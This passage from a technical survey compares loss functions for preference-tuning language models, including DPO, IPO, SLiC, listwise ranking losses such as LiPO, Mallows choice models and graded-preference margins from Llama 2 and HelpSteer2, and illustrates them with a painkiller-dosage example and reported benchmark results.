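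Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, object to constant margins for a different reason. A constant margin still pushes strongly on pairs that are in the right order but short of the target, which they consider wasted effort. Their method sets the margin to zero for pairs the model already ranks correctly and raises it for the others, and they report better ranking accuracy and benchmark results. These results are hard to reconcile with the FocalPO experiments, in which giving extra weight to wrongly ranked pairs did worse than ordinary DPO. The two methods may count different pairs as wrongly ranked, since AMaPO uses the model's length-adjusted probabilities and FocalPO uses DPO's score.

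### IPO and the problem of unanimous votes

Under DPO, unanimous votes override the reference policy. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduced IPO to prevent this.

A few annotators will often agree unanimously by chance, even when the population is divided. If 80% of people would prefer A and a developer asks three people at random, there is a 51% chance that all three pick A.

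"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" demonstrates the problem with three possible responses and one recorded comparison of each pair. The first response beat both of the others, and the second beat the third. DPO ended up putting all its probability on the first response at every β tested. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large.

To explain the difference, they wrote a general objective:

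maximise the average of Ψ(choice frequency) − β × (divergence from the reference policy).

Ψ can be any non-decreasing function. If Ψ converts a frequency into log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the objective has the same solution as RLHF and DPO. Log-odds go to infinity as the frequency approaches 100%, so a unanimous vote overwhelms the penalty. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) leaves the frequency unchanged. A response's reward is then its average win rate, the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random response from the pool that supplied the pairs. A win rate can't exceed 1, so the penalty always has some effect.

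The resulting loss is simple. If the score is DPO's, β times the log of the probability ratio, then up to a constant factor

loss = (score gap − ½)².

Every record has the same target of one half. When a share p prefers A, the average loss is p(g − ½)² + (1 − p)(g + ½)², which is lowest at

g = p − ½.

The paper's two-response example confirms this. Suppose A always beats B and the pool contains equal numbers of each. Half the time, A's random opponent is another copy of A, which counts as a win rate of one half. The rest of the time, the opponent is B, and A always wins. A's average win rate is therefore ¾ and B's is ¼, a difference of one half. If A instead beats B with probability p, the win rates are (½ + p)/2 and (3/2 − p)/2, and the difference is again p − ½.

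A 60% majority therefore produces a gap of 0.10 and a 99% majority a gap of 0.49. The second gap is 4.9 times the first, compared with 11.3 times under the logistic loss. The two losses can differ much more in their effect on the model's behaviour. If β is 0.1, a 90% majority prefers A, and the starting model gives A and B equal probability, IPO makes A about 55 times as probable as B, while DPO makes it about 3.5 billion times as probable.

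*Cal-DPO* (2024) lists not requiring the Bradley–Terry model as a potential advantage of SLiC and IPO. But IPO assumes that each additional annotator who prefers a response counts the same, so going from 50% to 60% support raises the reward as much as going from 90% to 100%. This rule is reasonable for an election, but it doesn't account for how much each voter cares, and in the painkiller case the typo still outweighs the overdose by 4.9 to one.

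An answer's average win rate also depends on which other answers are in the pool. Suppose dangerous answers make up 80% of the pool, clean and misspelled answers make up 10% each, and dangerous answers lose equally often to both. The gap in average win rate between clean and misspelled answers then falls from 0.49 to about 0.10, even though annotators' preferences about spelling haven't changed.

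A finite target can also leave a pair in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues proved that this happens, even at zero loss, when the reference policy favours the rejected answer strongly enough. With β at 0.1, IPO's target is to multiply the reference policy's odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by about 148. If the reference policy made the rejected answer 1,000 times as probable as the preferred one, a model with zero loss would still make it nearly seven times as probable. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that IPO controls only the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Both probabilities could fall to a tenth of their value without changing the loss, a weakness that DPO shares.

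When each pair has only one judge and the network memorises each pair separately, every IPO gap is one half, so IPO is as insensitive to the size of the majority as the hinge loss.

### Replies in DPO's favour

Only the ideal solution has infinite gaps, and training never reaches it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that stopping training early can limit the damage. They also explain why RLHF suffers less than DPO, even though both start from the Bradley–Terry model. In practice, RLHF's reward model underfits its data, so its gaps stay finite and the penalty can still constrain the language model trained on those rewards. DPO loses this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

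*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) restores the protection by training the language model to match the rewards of a separate reward model, which is called distillation. This performed about as well as earlier direct methods on unbiased preference data, and significantly better than DPO and IPO on biased data. IPO's constant target therefore doesn't seem to replace everything a reward model contributes.

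Label smoothing is an easier fix. The developer assumes that each record has some chance ε of being wrong and adjusts the logistic loss to account for it. A unanimous vote then leads to a gap of log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 if ε is 10%. This is RankNet's loss with a target probability of 0.9. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) found in *Provably Robust DPO* that DPO's performance deteriorated when they added a lot of noise to the preferences, and that it deteriorated less with a correction based on the noise rate than with smoothing.

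Real preferences are also seldom unanimous. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) give this as the reason DPO behaves reasonably well in practice. They wrote DPO, SLiC and IPO as one method with three interchangeable loss functions, leaving out SLiC's extra term, and compared them on a summarisation task in which an 11-billion-parameter model stood in for human judgment. As training moved each model away from its starting point, quality rose and then fell. Peak quality was about the same for all the losses and came at a similar distance from the starting point.

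The best β was around 1 for the squared loss and around 10 for the logistic and hinge losses. In a further test, with Google's PaLM 2 judging 2,000 summaries, the losses again performed roughly equally well, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, however, reports a consistent ranking for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with DPO ahead of IPO and IPO ahead of SLiC on every win rate listed. Since the best β varies so much between losses, a ranking like this may partly reflect how thoroughly each method was tuned.

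The mathematics gives one reason to expect similar results from DPO and IPO. Tang and colleagues show that while a model remains close to the reference policy, any smooth loss of this kind behaves like the squared loss with a rescaled β. DPO's logistic loss and IPO's squared loss differ mainly in how they handle lopsided votes and large gaps, and if training stops early, the model may never move far enough from the reference policy for this difference to matter.

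### When two losses are the same

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) presents Opal, an algorithm that distinguishes real differences between objectives from differences in notation. Opal breaks each method into its score, the weight it gives each pair, and the curve it applies to the gap between scores, then reduces these to a standard form. Of 33 methods, ten had the same form as DPO, including several derived from game theory. IPO and SLiC each fell into a class of their own.

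Gaikwad counts two methods as equivalent if they put responses in the same order and lead to the same best decisions. By this definition, label-smoothed DPO is equivalent to plain DPO, even though smoothing turns an infinite gap into a gap of 2.2. The definition is enough for sorting search results but not for tuning a language model, where the sizes of the gaps matter.

The conclusions about IPO and SLiC are also less certain than the one about smoothing, because Opal's conditions require a curve that always rises or always falls. IPO's squared loss falls until the gap reaches its target and then rises, and SLiC's hinge loss goes flat, so neither strictly meets the conditions.

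If both responses in every pair are drawn independently from the same pool, the logistic loss ranks responses by average win rate, exactly as IPO does. This is because, at the best Bradley–Terry fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its observed one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate. The two losses differ only in the distances between scores.

This casts doubt on an example in the IPO paper. The example has four responses, and the fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but usually loses to the other two. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that IPO picks the fourth response and DPO picks the first, because the 99% result inflates the first one's score. On their figures, the fourth has an average win rate of 69% and the first has 50%. If every pair appears equally often, an exact DPO fit should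 also choose the fourth, so the disagreement must have another cause, such as how they sampled or trained.

The hinge loss can change the order of responses. Suppose 51% of annotators prefer X to Y, 51% prefer X to Z, and 99% prefer Y to Z, with each pair equally common. Y has the highest average win rate, so the logistic and squared losses rank it first. The hinge loss gives X and Y the same score and Z a score one point lower. Raising X one point above Y would put it two points above Z, and the 49% who prefer Z to X would then add more loss than the X–Y pair would remove. The hinge loss therefore follows the majority vote for a pair considered alone, but may not when pairs share responses.

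Gaikwad's clearest example of a real difference is GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. GRPO samples a group of responses and rescales their rewards by the spread within the group. Two responses with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6 end up 2.0 apart if they are the only two in the group. If the group also includes two worse responses, with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2, the same two are only about 0.9 apart. Other responses can't change the gap in any of the losses in DPO's class, because that gap depends only on the two responses being compared and the prompt.

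The remaining differences are in the size of the gaps. The table below uses Tang and colleagues' scale, on which the hinge and squared losses both have a target of 1. This scale doubles IPO's gaps without changing their proportions. Each figure is the best gap for a pair considered alone.

| Loss | 51% | 60% | 99% | 100% | 99% gap relative to 60% gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.04 | 0.41 | 4.60 | infinite | 11.3 times |
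| Logistic with 10% smoothing | 0.03 | 0.32 | 2.11 | 2.20 | 6.5 times |
| Squared (IPO) | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 1 | 4.9 times |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 or more | equal |

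## Listwise losses and an experiment that compared seven objectives

To collect comparisons quickly, OpenAI had InstructGPT's annotators rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. For training, OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, six for a list of four and 36 for a list of nine, and averaged the pairwise logistic loss over each prompt's pairs.

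Pairs from one ranking depend on each other, since someone who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, because each response from a list of nine appeared in eight separate updates. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together stopped the overfitting and saved a lot of computation.

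Before ranking the responses, the annotators rated each one from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it gave harmful advice. For the painkiller question, an annotator might have rated A, B and C at 7, 6 and 1 and marked C as harmful, but the reward model's loss used only the ranking.

A listwise loss treats a ranking as a single example rather than splitting it into pairs. Search researchers had developed several such losses by 2008, and they differ in which information they use from the list.

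### ListNet and the sizes of the grades

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007), in *Learning to Rank*, argued that pairwise training ignores the fact that ranking is a prediction about a list. Their method, ListNet, converts the grades into one probability distribution and the scores into another, then trains the scores until the two match. In principle the distributions cover every possible order of the list, but eight items can stand in 40,320 orders. In practice ListNet uses only the probability that each item comes first. Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The LambdaLoss Framework for Ranking Metric Optimization*, give the formula:

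loss = −Σ (target share of i) × log(exp(score of i) / Σ exp(scores)),

where the target share of i is exp(grade of i) / Σ exp(grades). Exponentiating a set of numbers and rescaling them to add up to one is known as a softmax.

Grades of 4, 3 and 0 give A, B and C target shares of 72%, 27% and 1%. The loss is lowest when the score gaps equal the grade gaps, which are 1 between A and B and 3 between B and C. The dangerous dose therefore matters three times as much as the typo. ListNet gets this right because a grader put C three steps below B and the formula gives every step the same value.

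Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*, saw the preferred gap as a flaw. With two documents, ListNet's loss starts to rise again once the score gap exceeds the grade gap. A ranker that gets the order right by a wide margin can then have a higher loss than one that gets it wrong. This criticism is fair when only the order matters. In preference tuning the size of the gap matters too, so a loss with a finite preferred gap could be useful if the grades mean what they seem to mean.

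The conversion from grades to shares is also a choice. Liu and colleagues test a version that divides each grade by the sum of the grades, without exponentials. The grades 4, 3 and 0 then become shares of 57%, 43% and 0%. The best gap between A and B shrinks to 0.29, and the best gap between B and C becomes infinite.

### ListMLE and the order alone

ListMLE, which Xia and colleagues proposed instead, discards the grades and keeps the order. It rests on the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to lists by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best response from the whole list, then the best of those that remain, and so on down. Each choice follows a softmax of the scores:

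P(ranking) = Π exp(score of i) / (sum of exp(score) over i and everything ranked below it).

The loss is −log P(ranking). If A, B and C have scores of 4, 3 and 0, A comes first with probability 72% and B then beats C with probability 95%, so the correct ranking has a probability of 69% and a loss of 0.38. With two responses, the formula reduces to the pairwise logistic loss. As in DPO, widening the gap between scores always lowers the loss, however wide the gap already is. Grades of 4, 3 and 0 have the same effect as grades of 4, 3 and 2 because the loss uses only their order.

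ListMLE counts evidence more sensibly than InstructGPT's method. It treats a ranking of nine responses as eight choices, while InstructGPT's method splits the ranking into 36 comparisons and treats them as independent judgments. If annotators ranked according to Plackett–Luce, the two methods would still arrive at the same scores given enough data, because Plackett–Luce implies Bradley–Terry for every pair.

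Plackett–Luce also assumes that the odds between two responses don't depend on what else is on the list. Near-duplicates break this assumption. Suppose answer D states the painkiller dose and answer E tells the user to follow the leaflet, and each is the favourite of half the annotators. If the list gains a copy of D with one comma moved, all three answers have equal scores, so the model predicts that annotators will pick each a third of the time. But the half who preferred E would presumably still pick it, and the other half would split between D and its copy.

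Training reverses this reasoning by inferring scores from choices, and the result depends on how much of the ranking the loss uses. Suppose half the annotators rank E first and the other half rank it last, with D and its copy in either order in the other two places. The best-fitting scores are as follows.

| What the loss uses | E's score minus D's |
|---|---|
| First choices only | +0.69 |
| Whole rankings (ListMLE) | −0.25 |
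| All pairs (logistic loss) | 0 |

E and D are equally popular in all three rows. With β at 0.1 and a reference policy that gives them equal probability, training on first choices would make E about 1,000 times as probable as D, while ListMLE would make it about a twelfth as probable. Only breaking the ranking into pairs, seemingly the crudest option here, keeps the two answers equally probable. The example matters for language models because developers usually draw several responses from the same model, and these responses often resemble each other.

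### LambdaLoss and the top of the page

People read search results from the top and often stop early. Search researchers therefore measure quality with metrics that give the top positions more weight. The usual one is discounted cumulative gain (DCG):

DCG = Σ gain / discount, with gain = 2^grade − 1 and discount = log₂(1 + position).

The painkiller answers have gains of 15, 7 and 0, and the first three positions have discounts of 1, 1.58 and 2. The correct order has a DCG of 15 + 4.42 + 0, or 19.42. Normalised DCG (NDCG) divides a ranking's DCG by this best possible value, so a perfect ranking gets 1.

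Gradient descent can't maximise DCG directly. A small change in the scores leaves the order as it was, so DCG stays flat, and then it jumps when two documents swap places. LambdaRank, which Burges and two colleagues introduced in 2006, gets around this by weighting each pair's logistic loss by the amount DCG would change if the two documents swapped:

weight = |difference in gain| × |difference in 1/discount|

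loss = Σ weight × log(1 + exp(−score gap)).

The procedure worked well for years before anyone knew what it was minimising as a whole. Wang and colleagues answered this with a general framework called LambdaLoss. In their derivation, the weight is the exponent on the Bradley–Terry probability. Unless the weight is 1, the chance that A beats B and the chance that B beats A no longer add up to 1, so the weight is hard to read as a fact about how people choose. It makes more sense as an estimate of how much a mistake matters to someone using a search engine.

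The table gives the weights for the painkiller answers, for three orders in which a partly trained model might rank them.

| Model's current order | A–B (spelling) | B–C (dangerous dose) | A–C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2.95 | 0.92 | 7.50 |
| C, A, B | 1.05 | 3.50 | 5.54 |
| C, B, A | 1.05 | 2.58 | 7.50 |

In the correct order, the spelling error has more than three times the weight of the dangerous dose. This is partly because the gain doubles with each grade, so the single step from 3 to 4 adds 8, while the three steps from 0 to 3 add only 7. The rest of the difference comes from the discount, which changes more between the first two positions than between the second and third. If the gain equaled the grade, the two weights would be almost equal, at 0.37 and 0.39.

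This is a reasonable way to run a search engine. A reader who finds what they need in the first result loses nothing if the third is useless, and can quickly skip a useless page in second place. The formula gives the lowest grade a gain of zero, so it treats a harmful answer the same as an irrelevant one, as a wasted slot. But a chatbot's user gets one answer, drawn at random according to the model's probabilities, and can't skip past C to something better.

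LambdaLoss still gives the pair A–C the largest weight in every row. When the model ranks C first, B–C also outweighs the spelling pair, by at least 2.5 to one, so the loss pushes hardest against a dangerous answer while it is at the top. Once the model has the whole order right, the spelling pair outweighs B–C.

DPO scores a response relative to the reference policy, so C can also be last on the list while the model still writes it often.

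### The LiPO experiment

Liu and colleagues tried seven losses on language models, using DPO's score throughout and changing only the formula applied to it. They used two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying to users in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data. They first fine-tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on example responses, then had it write eight responses to each prompt.

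An 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained on human comparisons estimated the probability that each response would beat each of the others. A response's label was the average of these probabilities over the list, between 0 and 1. This amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that adds up wins. The pairwise losses used every pair from the list of eight, so they had as much data as the listwise losses.

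The figures below are win rates against the example response in the fine-tuning data. The reward model that made the labels judged one set of comparisons, and Google's PaLM 2 judged the other.

| Loss | Reddit, reward model | Reddit, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise squared error | 49.4% | 39.9% | 57.6% | 22.0% |
| Pointwise cross-entropy | 64.1% | 49.3% | 71.4% | 25.7% |
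| Listwise softmax | 75.4% | 58.6% | 73.2% | 28.9% |
| Pairwise hinge (SLiC) | 87.2% | 67.2% | 89.7% | 42.1% |
| Pairwise logistic (DPO) | 88.5% | 67.1% | 91.1% | 44.8% |
| ListMLE | 88.3% | 67.1% | 90.6% | 43.3% |
| LambdaLoss | 90.6% | 68.3% | 92.6% | 47.9% |

Liu and colleagues conclude from the pointwise results that labels alone are not enough and that training needs comparisons. A more specific explanation may be that squared error pulls every score towards a positive label, which requires every response to become more probable than under the reference policy, even one that lost every comparison. With β at 0.05, the value used here, an average response with a label of 0.5 would have to become about 22,000 times as probable. Cross-entropy reduces this problem because a label of 0.5 corresponds to a score of zero, which leaves the response as probable as under the reference policy. It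 did better than squared error in all four columns.

The softmax loss did poorly too. Liu and colleagues think it suits sparse labels, such as search results where the user clicked one link. Eight samples from the same language model are all fairly plausible, so most have middling labels. Another possible reason is that every loss used the same β. When Tang, Guo and colleagues compared DPO, SLiC and IPO, the best β differed tenfold from one loss to another. Some of the spread in the table may therefore reflect a β that happened to suit certain losses.

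ListMLE did no better than the pairwise logistic loss, so using the whole list is not enough to improve results. LambdaLoss came first in all four columns and was the only loss that kept improving reliably as the lists grew longer, although most of the others gained something from having more than two responses. Liu and colleagues call this use of LambdaLoss LiPO-λ. When they removed either the gain or the discount from its weights, performance fell on both tasks.

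### One reward model as teacher and examiner

The experiment used the same reward model to label the training data, choose which saved version of each model to keep, and grade the results. On held-out human comparisons, the reward model had picked the response people preferred 73% of the time for summaries and 70% for dialogue. A language model that learned the reward model's errors would be graded higher for repeating them.

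PaLM 2 served as a check on this problem, and its win rates were much lower. LambdaLoss's dialogue responses beat the example responses 92.6% of the time when scored by the reward model, but only 47.9% of the time when judged by PaLM 2. On Reddit, LambdaLoss's lead over the logistic loss under PaLM 2 was only 1.2 points, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Its three-point lead on dialogue is more convincing.

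Liu and colleagues also paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare responses from models trained with the logistic loss, ListMLE and LambdaLoss. Three raters judged each item without knowing which model produced which response, and they could say they had no preference. Here are the shares of items on which each model's response was judged best.

| Task and model size | LambdaLoss | Pairwise logistic | ListMLE |
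|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 770 million parameters | 40% | 19% | 16% |
| Dialogue, 770 million parameters | 27% | 20% | 20% |
| Reddit, 11 billion parameters | 27% | 25% | 19% |

The first row is the experiment's best evidence for LambdaLoss. But its lead over the logistic loss fell from 21 points to 2 when the policy grew from 770 million parameters to 11 billion. On a five-point quality scale, the two 11-billion-parameter models scored 3.90 and 3.86. Both sizes are small by current standards, and these results give no reason to expect the advantage to return in a bigger model.

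Liu and colleagues also ran a test using rankings made by people instead of a reward model. They took these from OpenAssistant, a public dataset of conversations, and kept only the English prompts with exactly three ranked responses. With PaLM 2 as the judge, LambdaLoss had a win rate of 27.1%, compared with 25.5% for the logistic loss and 23.5% for ListMLE. The test set had only 155 prompts, so the lead over the logistic loss amounts to two or three prompts.

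The experiment can't show whether LambdaLoss did well because it used how strongly people preferred one response to another, since the labels contained no such information. The reward model had learned from pairwise choices, so its probabilities estimated how often people would choose one response over another. In the painkiller example, if 95% of people choose A over B, 95% choose B over C and nearly all choose A over C, the three labels are 0.82, 0.50 and 0.18. These labels put B halfway between a clean answer and a dangerous one, just as the logistic loss did. LambdaLoss would then give the spelling pair 3.5 times the weight of the dangerous-dose pair.

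The OpenAssistant labels had an even weaker basis, because any three responses ranked first, second and third received labels of 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17, however much they differed. The experiment does support weighting pairs by their place in the list, at least for small models. But neither of the main tasks was designed to test whether the same weights are safe when the worst answer could hurt someone.

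### Training on the metric itself

In *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024) went further than LambdaLoss by training on a smoothed version of NDCG. Their method replaces the sorting step with a table giving the probability that each response falls in each position. A temperature setting controls how closely the table approximates a real sort. Small changes in the scores now change the table slightly, so gradient descent can optimize the metric as a whole.

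For the painkiller answers, NDCG is 0.95 for the order A, C, B and 0.85 for the order B, A, C. Such a model would therefore learn to treat ranking the dangerous answer above the misspelled one as a smaller error than ranking the misspelled answer above the clean one.

Zhao, Wang and Yin built lists of eight responses from UltraFeedback and a Llama 3 model, and used a separate reward model to label them. They trained models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They report that their method outperformed the pairwise and listwise alternatives, including ListMLE and the LambdaRank weighting, on their own test set and on general chat benchmarks.

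They also varied the pairs used for DPO. Pairing the best response with each of the others worked better than pairing it only with the worst, and adding all the remaining pairs made little further difference. Their explanation is that the worst response is often so bad that a model learns little from rejecting it, and that it learns more from rejecting a plausible wrong answer.

### Choosing the best few

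Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, questioned the choice model instead of the metric. In their framework, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization, the judge picks the single best response or ranks the best few. The framework works with many models of how the judge makes these choices. One of the two they tested was the multinomial logit, which is what economists call Plackett–Luce.

The other comes from *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices* (2022). A Mallows model starts from a single correct ranking and treats the rankings that people give as noisy copies of it. In this version, the probability of picking a response depends only on how many others in the list should rank above it:

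P(picking y) = φ^r / (1 + φ + … + φ^(n−1)),

where r is that number, n is the length of the list, and φ, between 0 and 1, measures how noisy the choices are for that prompt. If φ is 1/9, the better of two responses wins 90% of the time, however much better it is. By assumption, B beats C exactly as often as A beats B. Choice frequency then contains no information about strength of preference, so the model avoids the mistake of treating an obvious typo as a large defect. It has no means of finding out that the overdose is a large one either.

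This Mallows model is also top-heavy. When a judge ranks A first and B second and leaves C out, the training loss is proportional to

2σ(score of B − score of A) + σ(score of C − score of B).

The spelling comparison counts double. If the judge names only the best answer, A, the loss compares A with B and C on equal terms but never compares B with C.

The Mallows loss has its largest gradient when two scores are close, whereas DPO has its largest gradient on the pairs the model misranks most. Under the Mallows loss, a pair misranked by a score difference of 4 gets less than a tenth of the gradient that a close pair gets. FocalPO also reduces the weight of misranked pairs.

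Tang and Feng trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on lists of up to five responses and used another reward model as the judge. The first two columns below come from AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-corrected figures adjust for judges' tendency to favour longer answers.

| Method | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate | Win rate on UltraFeedback |
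|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.2% | 41.2% | 62.4% |
| DPO on all pairs from a top-two ranking | 38.5% | 33.0% | 52.0% |
| Logit, best response only | 48.1% | 41.3% | 64.6% |
| Logit, top two | 47.7% | 40.1% | 64.0% |
| Mallows, pairs | 48.7% | 39.3% | 66.3% |
| Mallows, best response only | 51.2% | 39.2% | 67.6% |
| Mallows, top two | 53.0% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

The Mallows loss with top-two rankings beat DPO by 13 points before the correction for length and by less than one point after it. Most of the apparent gain on that benchmark may therefore have come from longer answers. With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, DPO scored higher on the length-corrected measure, 58.0% to 55.6%. The Mallows loss had its clearest win with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, where it scored 29.6% to DPO's 23.3%.

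Richer feedback helped less than the paper's title might suggest. Under the logit model, a top-two ranking did slightly worse than a single best choice on all three measures. The Mallows loss got most of its uncorrected advantage over DPO from ordinary pairs. Training DPO on all the pairs from a top-two ranking made it worse, which is in tension with the LiPO finding that DPO benefits from more responses per prompt.

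Tang and Feng also varied how many of the five responses the judge ranked. On AlpacaEval 2, before correcting for length, the model trained with the Mallows loss had a win rate of 51.2% when the judge ranked only the top response, 53.0% with the top two, 52.6% with the top three and 51.1% with the top four, which determines the full order. They suggest that lower-ranked responses are harder to tell apart and so add noise, and they recommend short lists and short rankings. If several of the five answers to the painkiller question were correct, a top-two ranking would not record whether the misspelled dose or the dangerous one was worse.

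## Graded judgments in Llama 2 and HelpSteer2

InstructGPT's annotators rated every response they ranked, but OpenAI left the ratings out of the reward model's loss. Meta included a rating in the loss when it built the chat version of Llama 2, its family of openly released models. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses from different versions of the model and chose one. They then recorded whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches.

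### A target margin for each rating

The rating sets a target margin m, which the loss subtracts from the score gap:

loss = −log σ(score gap − m).

If the margin m is 3, a score gap of 3 gives a loss of 0.69, the same as two equal scores give without a margin. The margin only shifts the loss curve, so widening the gap beyond m still lowers the loss.

Touvron and colleagues tried two sets of margins on the reward model for helpfulness.

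| Version | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small margin | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Large margin | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

They then measured how often each model gave the preferred response the higher score on held-out comparisons.

| Version | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
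| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margin | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large margin | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The large margin improved accuracy most where the responses differed most, by 1.6 points over no margin. On the least separable pairs, it scored 0.2 points below no margin and 0.7 points below the small margin. Touvron and colleagues treat this as a real drawback, though the 0.2-point drop could easily be chance in a test set with 1,000 comparisons from each batch. They accepted it because they thought accuracy on clearly different responses mattered most for the finished model.

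The margin also changed the reward model's scores. On the test set, they went from a single broad spread to clustering towards the extremes and beginning to split into two groups, especially with the large margin. Accuracy doesn't measure this change, but it matters for reinforcement learning because stretching the score gaps has much the same effect as lowering β. Touvron and colleagues warned that the training algorithm could be sensitive to this change and recommended further research on calibrating rewards.

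According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta kept Llama 2's reward model objective but removed the margin term because it saw "diminishing improvements after data scaling". Annotators still rated the strength of their preference on four levels, but Meta now used these ratings to decide which pairs to train on.

One plausible explanation is that the grade had become redundant. Touvron and colleagues note that annotators agree more often about pairs that differ more. Given enough comparisons, the plain logistic loss will therefore widen the gaps on most of those pairs without using the grade. The exceptions are pairs like the clean and the misspelled answer, where nearly everyone agrees which is better but the difference hardly matters. Accuracy wouldn't reveal a problem there, since the model can order such a pair correctly with a gap of any size.

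### One pair and three uses for its grade

A grade can also serve as a weight on the loss, or as a number for the model to predict. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), from NVIDIA, compared all three uses. Annotators chose among three strengths of preference, "slightly better", "better" and "much better", which the developers coded as 1, 2 and 3.

The annotators' guidelines say to choose "much better" when one answer is correct and the other isn't, so the misspelled answer B beats the dangerous answer C with a strength of 3. If the model in training scores B at 2 and C at 1, the gap between them is 1.

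**If the grade is a target margin**, a pair with a reward gap of 1 and a grade of 3 has a loss of −log σ(1 − 3), or 2.13. The gradient widening the gap has magnitude 0.88, compared with 0.27 under the plain logistic loss. It is still 0.5 when the gap reaches 3.

When used **as a weight**, the grade multiplies the plain loss by 3, which gives 0.94. Wang and colleagues introduced this as the scaled Bradley–Terry loss. The push is 0.81, nearly as strong as with the margin, but it falls to 0.14 once the gap reaches 3.

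A reward model can be trained to **predict the grade as a number**, with each answer graded separately. If annotators rated B at 3 and C at 0, training reduces the squared errors by moving B's score towards 3 and C's towards 0. It stops when the gap between the scores is exactly 3, and it would shrink a gap of 5.

The three methods also lead to different gaps by the end of training. Suppose 95% of annotators call A slightly better than B, and 95% call B much better than C. For simplicity, suppose also that the other 5% in each case hold the opposite preference equally strongly, and that the average ratings for A, B and C are 4, 3 and 0.

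| Use of the grade | Best gap, A over B | Best gap, B over C |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain logistic loss) | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Target margin of 1 or 3 | 3.90 | 5.89 |
| Weight of 1 or 3 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Number to predict | 1 | 3 |

The target margin adds to the gap that choice frequency implies, so the overdose counts 1.5 times as much as the typo. Regression on the ratings ignores choice frequency, so the overdose counts three times as much as the typo.

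The weighted loss makes no difference here, because tripling every record about a pair, for and against, leaves the minimum of the loss where it was. The weight matters when pairs compete, for example when the network can't fit both. It also matters when one side's preference is stronger than the other's. If the 5% who preferred C thought it only slightly better, the weighted vote would be 57 to 1 instead of 19 to 1, and the gap would rise to 4.04. The grade then acts as extra votes, much as Wang and colleagues suggest when they compare their loss to sampling the stronger preferences repeatedly.

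### The comparison in HelpSteer2-Preference

Researchers had rarely been able to compare these methods fairly, because datasets contained either ratings of single responses or choices between two responses. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset already had ratings from 0 to 4 for about 10,000 prompts with two responses each. Wang and colleagues added preferences between those responses so that researchers could train every method on the same prompts and responses.

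Three to five annotators judged each pair. They could not choose a tie, but they could mark both responses as invalid. Wang and colleagues averaged the three labels closest to one another and rounded the result. They then removed pairs with wide disagreement or an average near zero, which left 6,766 pairs for training. They trained reward models from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with one response known to be better and one known to be worse.

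| Method | Trained from scratch | Started from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | – |
| Plain logistic loss | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Target margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that it matters little whether developers collect ratings or preferences, as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels. Only the weighted loss improved on the regression model it started from. The margin loss tied with the plain loss overall, but the margin raised the score on safety questions from 90.5 to 94.6 and lowered the score on mathematics and coding from 97.9 to 94.8.

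These leads are small. For every method, Wang and colleagues saved several versions of the model and reported the one that scored highest on RewardBench, the same test used to compare the methods. A gap of about one point could be partly due to a lucky choice of version.

HelpSteer2's explanation for the margin's weakness is also incomplete. The margin gives a loss of 2.13 to a pair with a reward gap of 1 and a preference strength of 3, although the model has ordered the pair correctly. HelpSteer2 suggests that such a high loss could lead the model away from predictions that were already right. But the gradient for that pair widens the gap in the right direction, so any harm has to come from disturbing the order of other pairs. A second argument seems stronger. Annotators make more mistakes when the difference is slight, and the weighted loss gives those labels the least influence.

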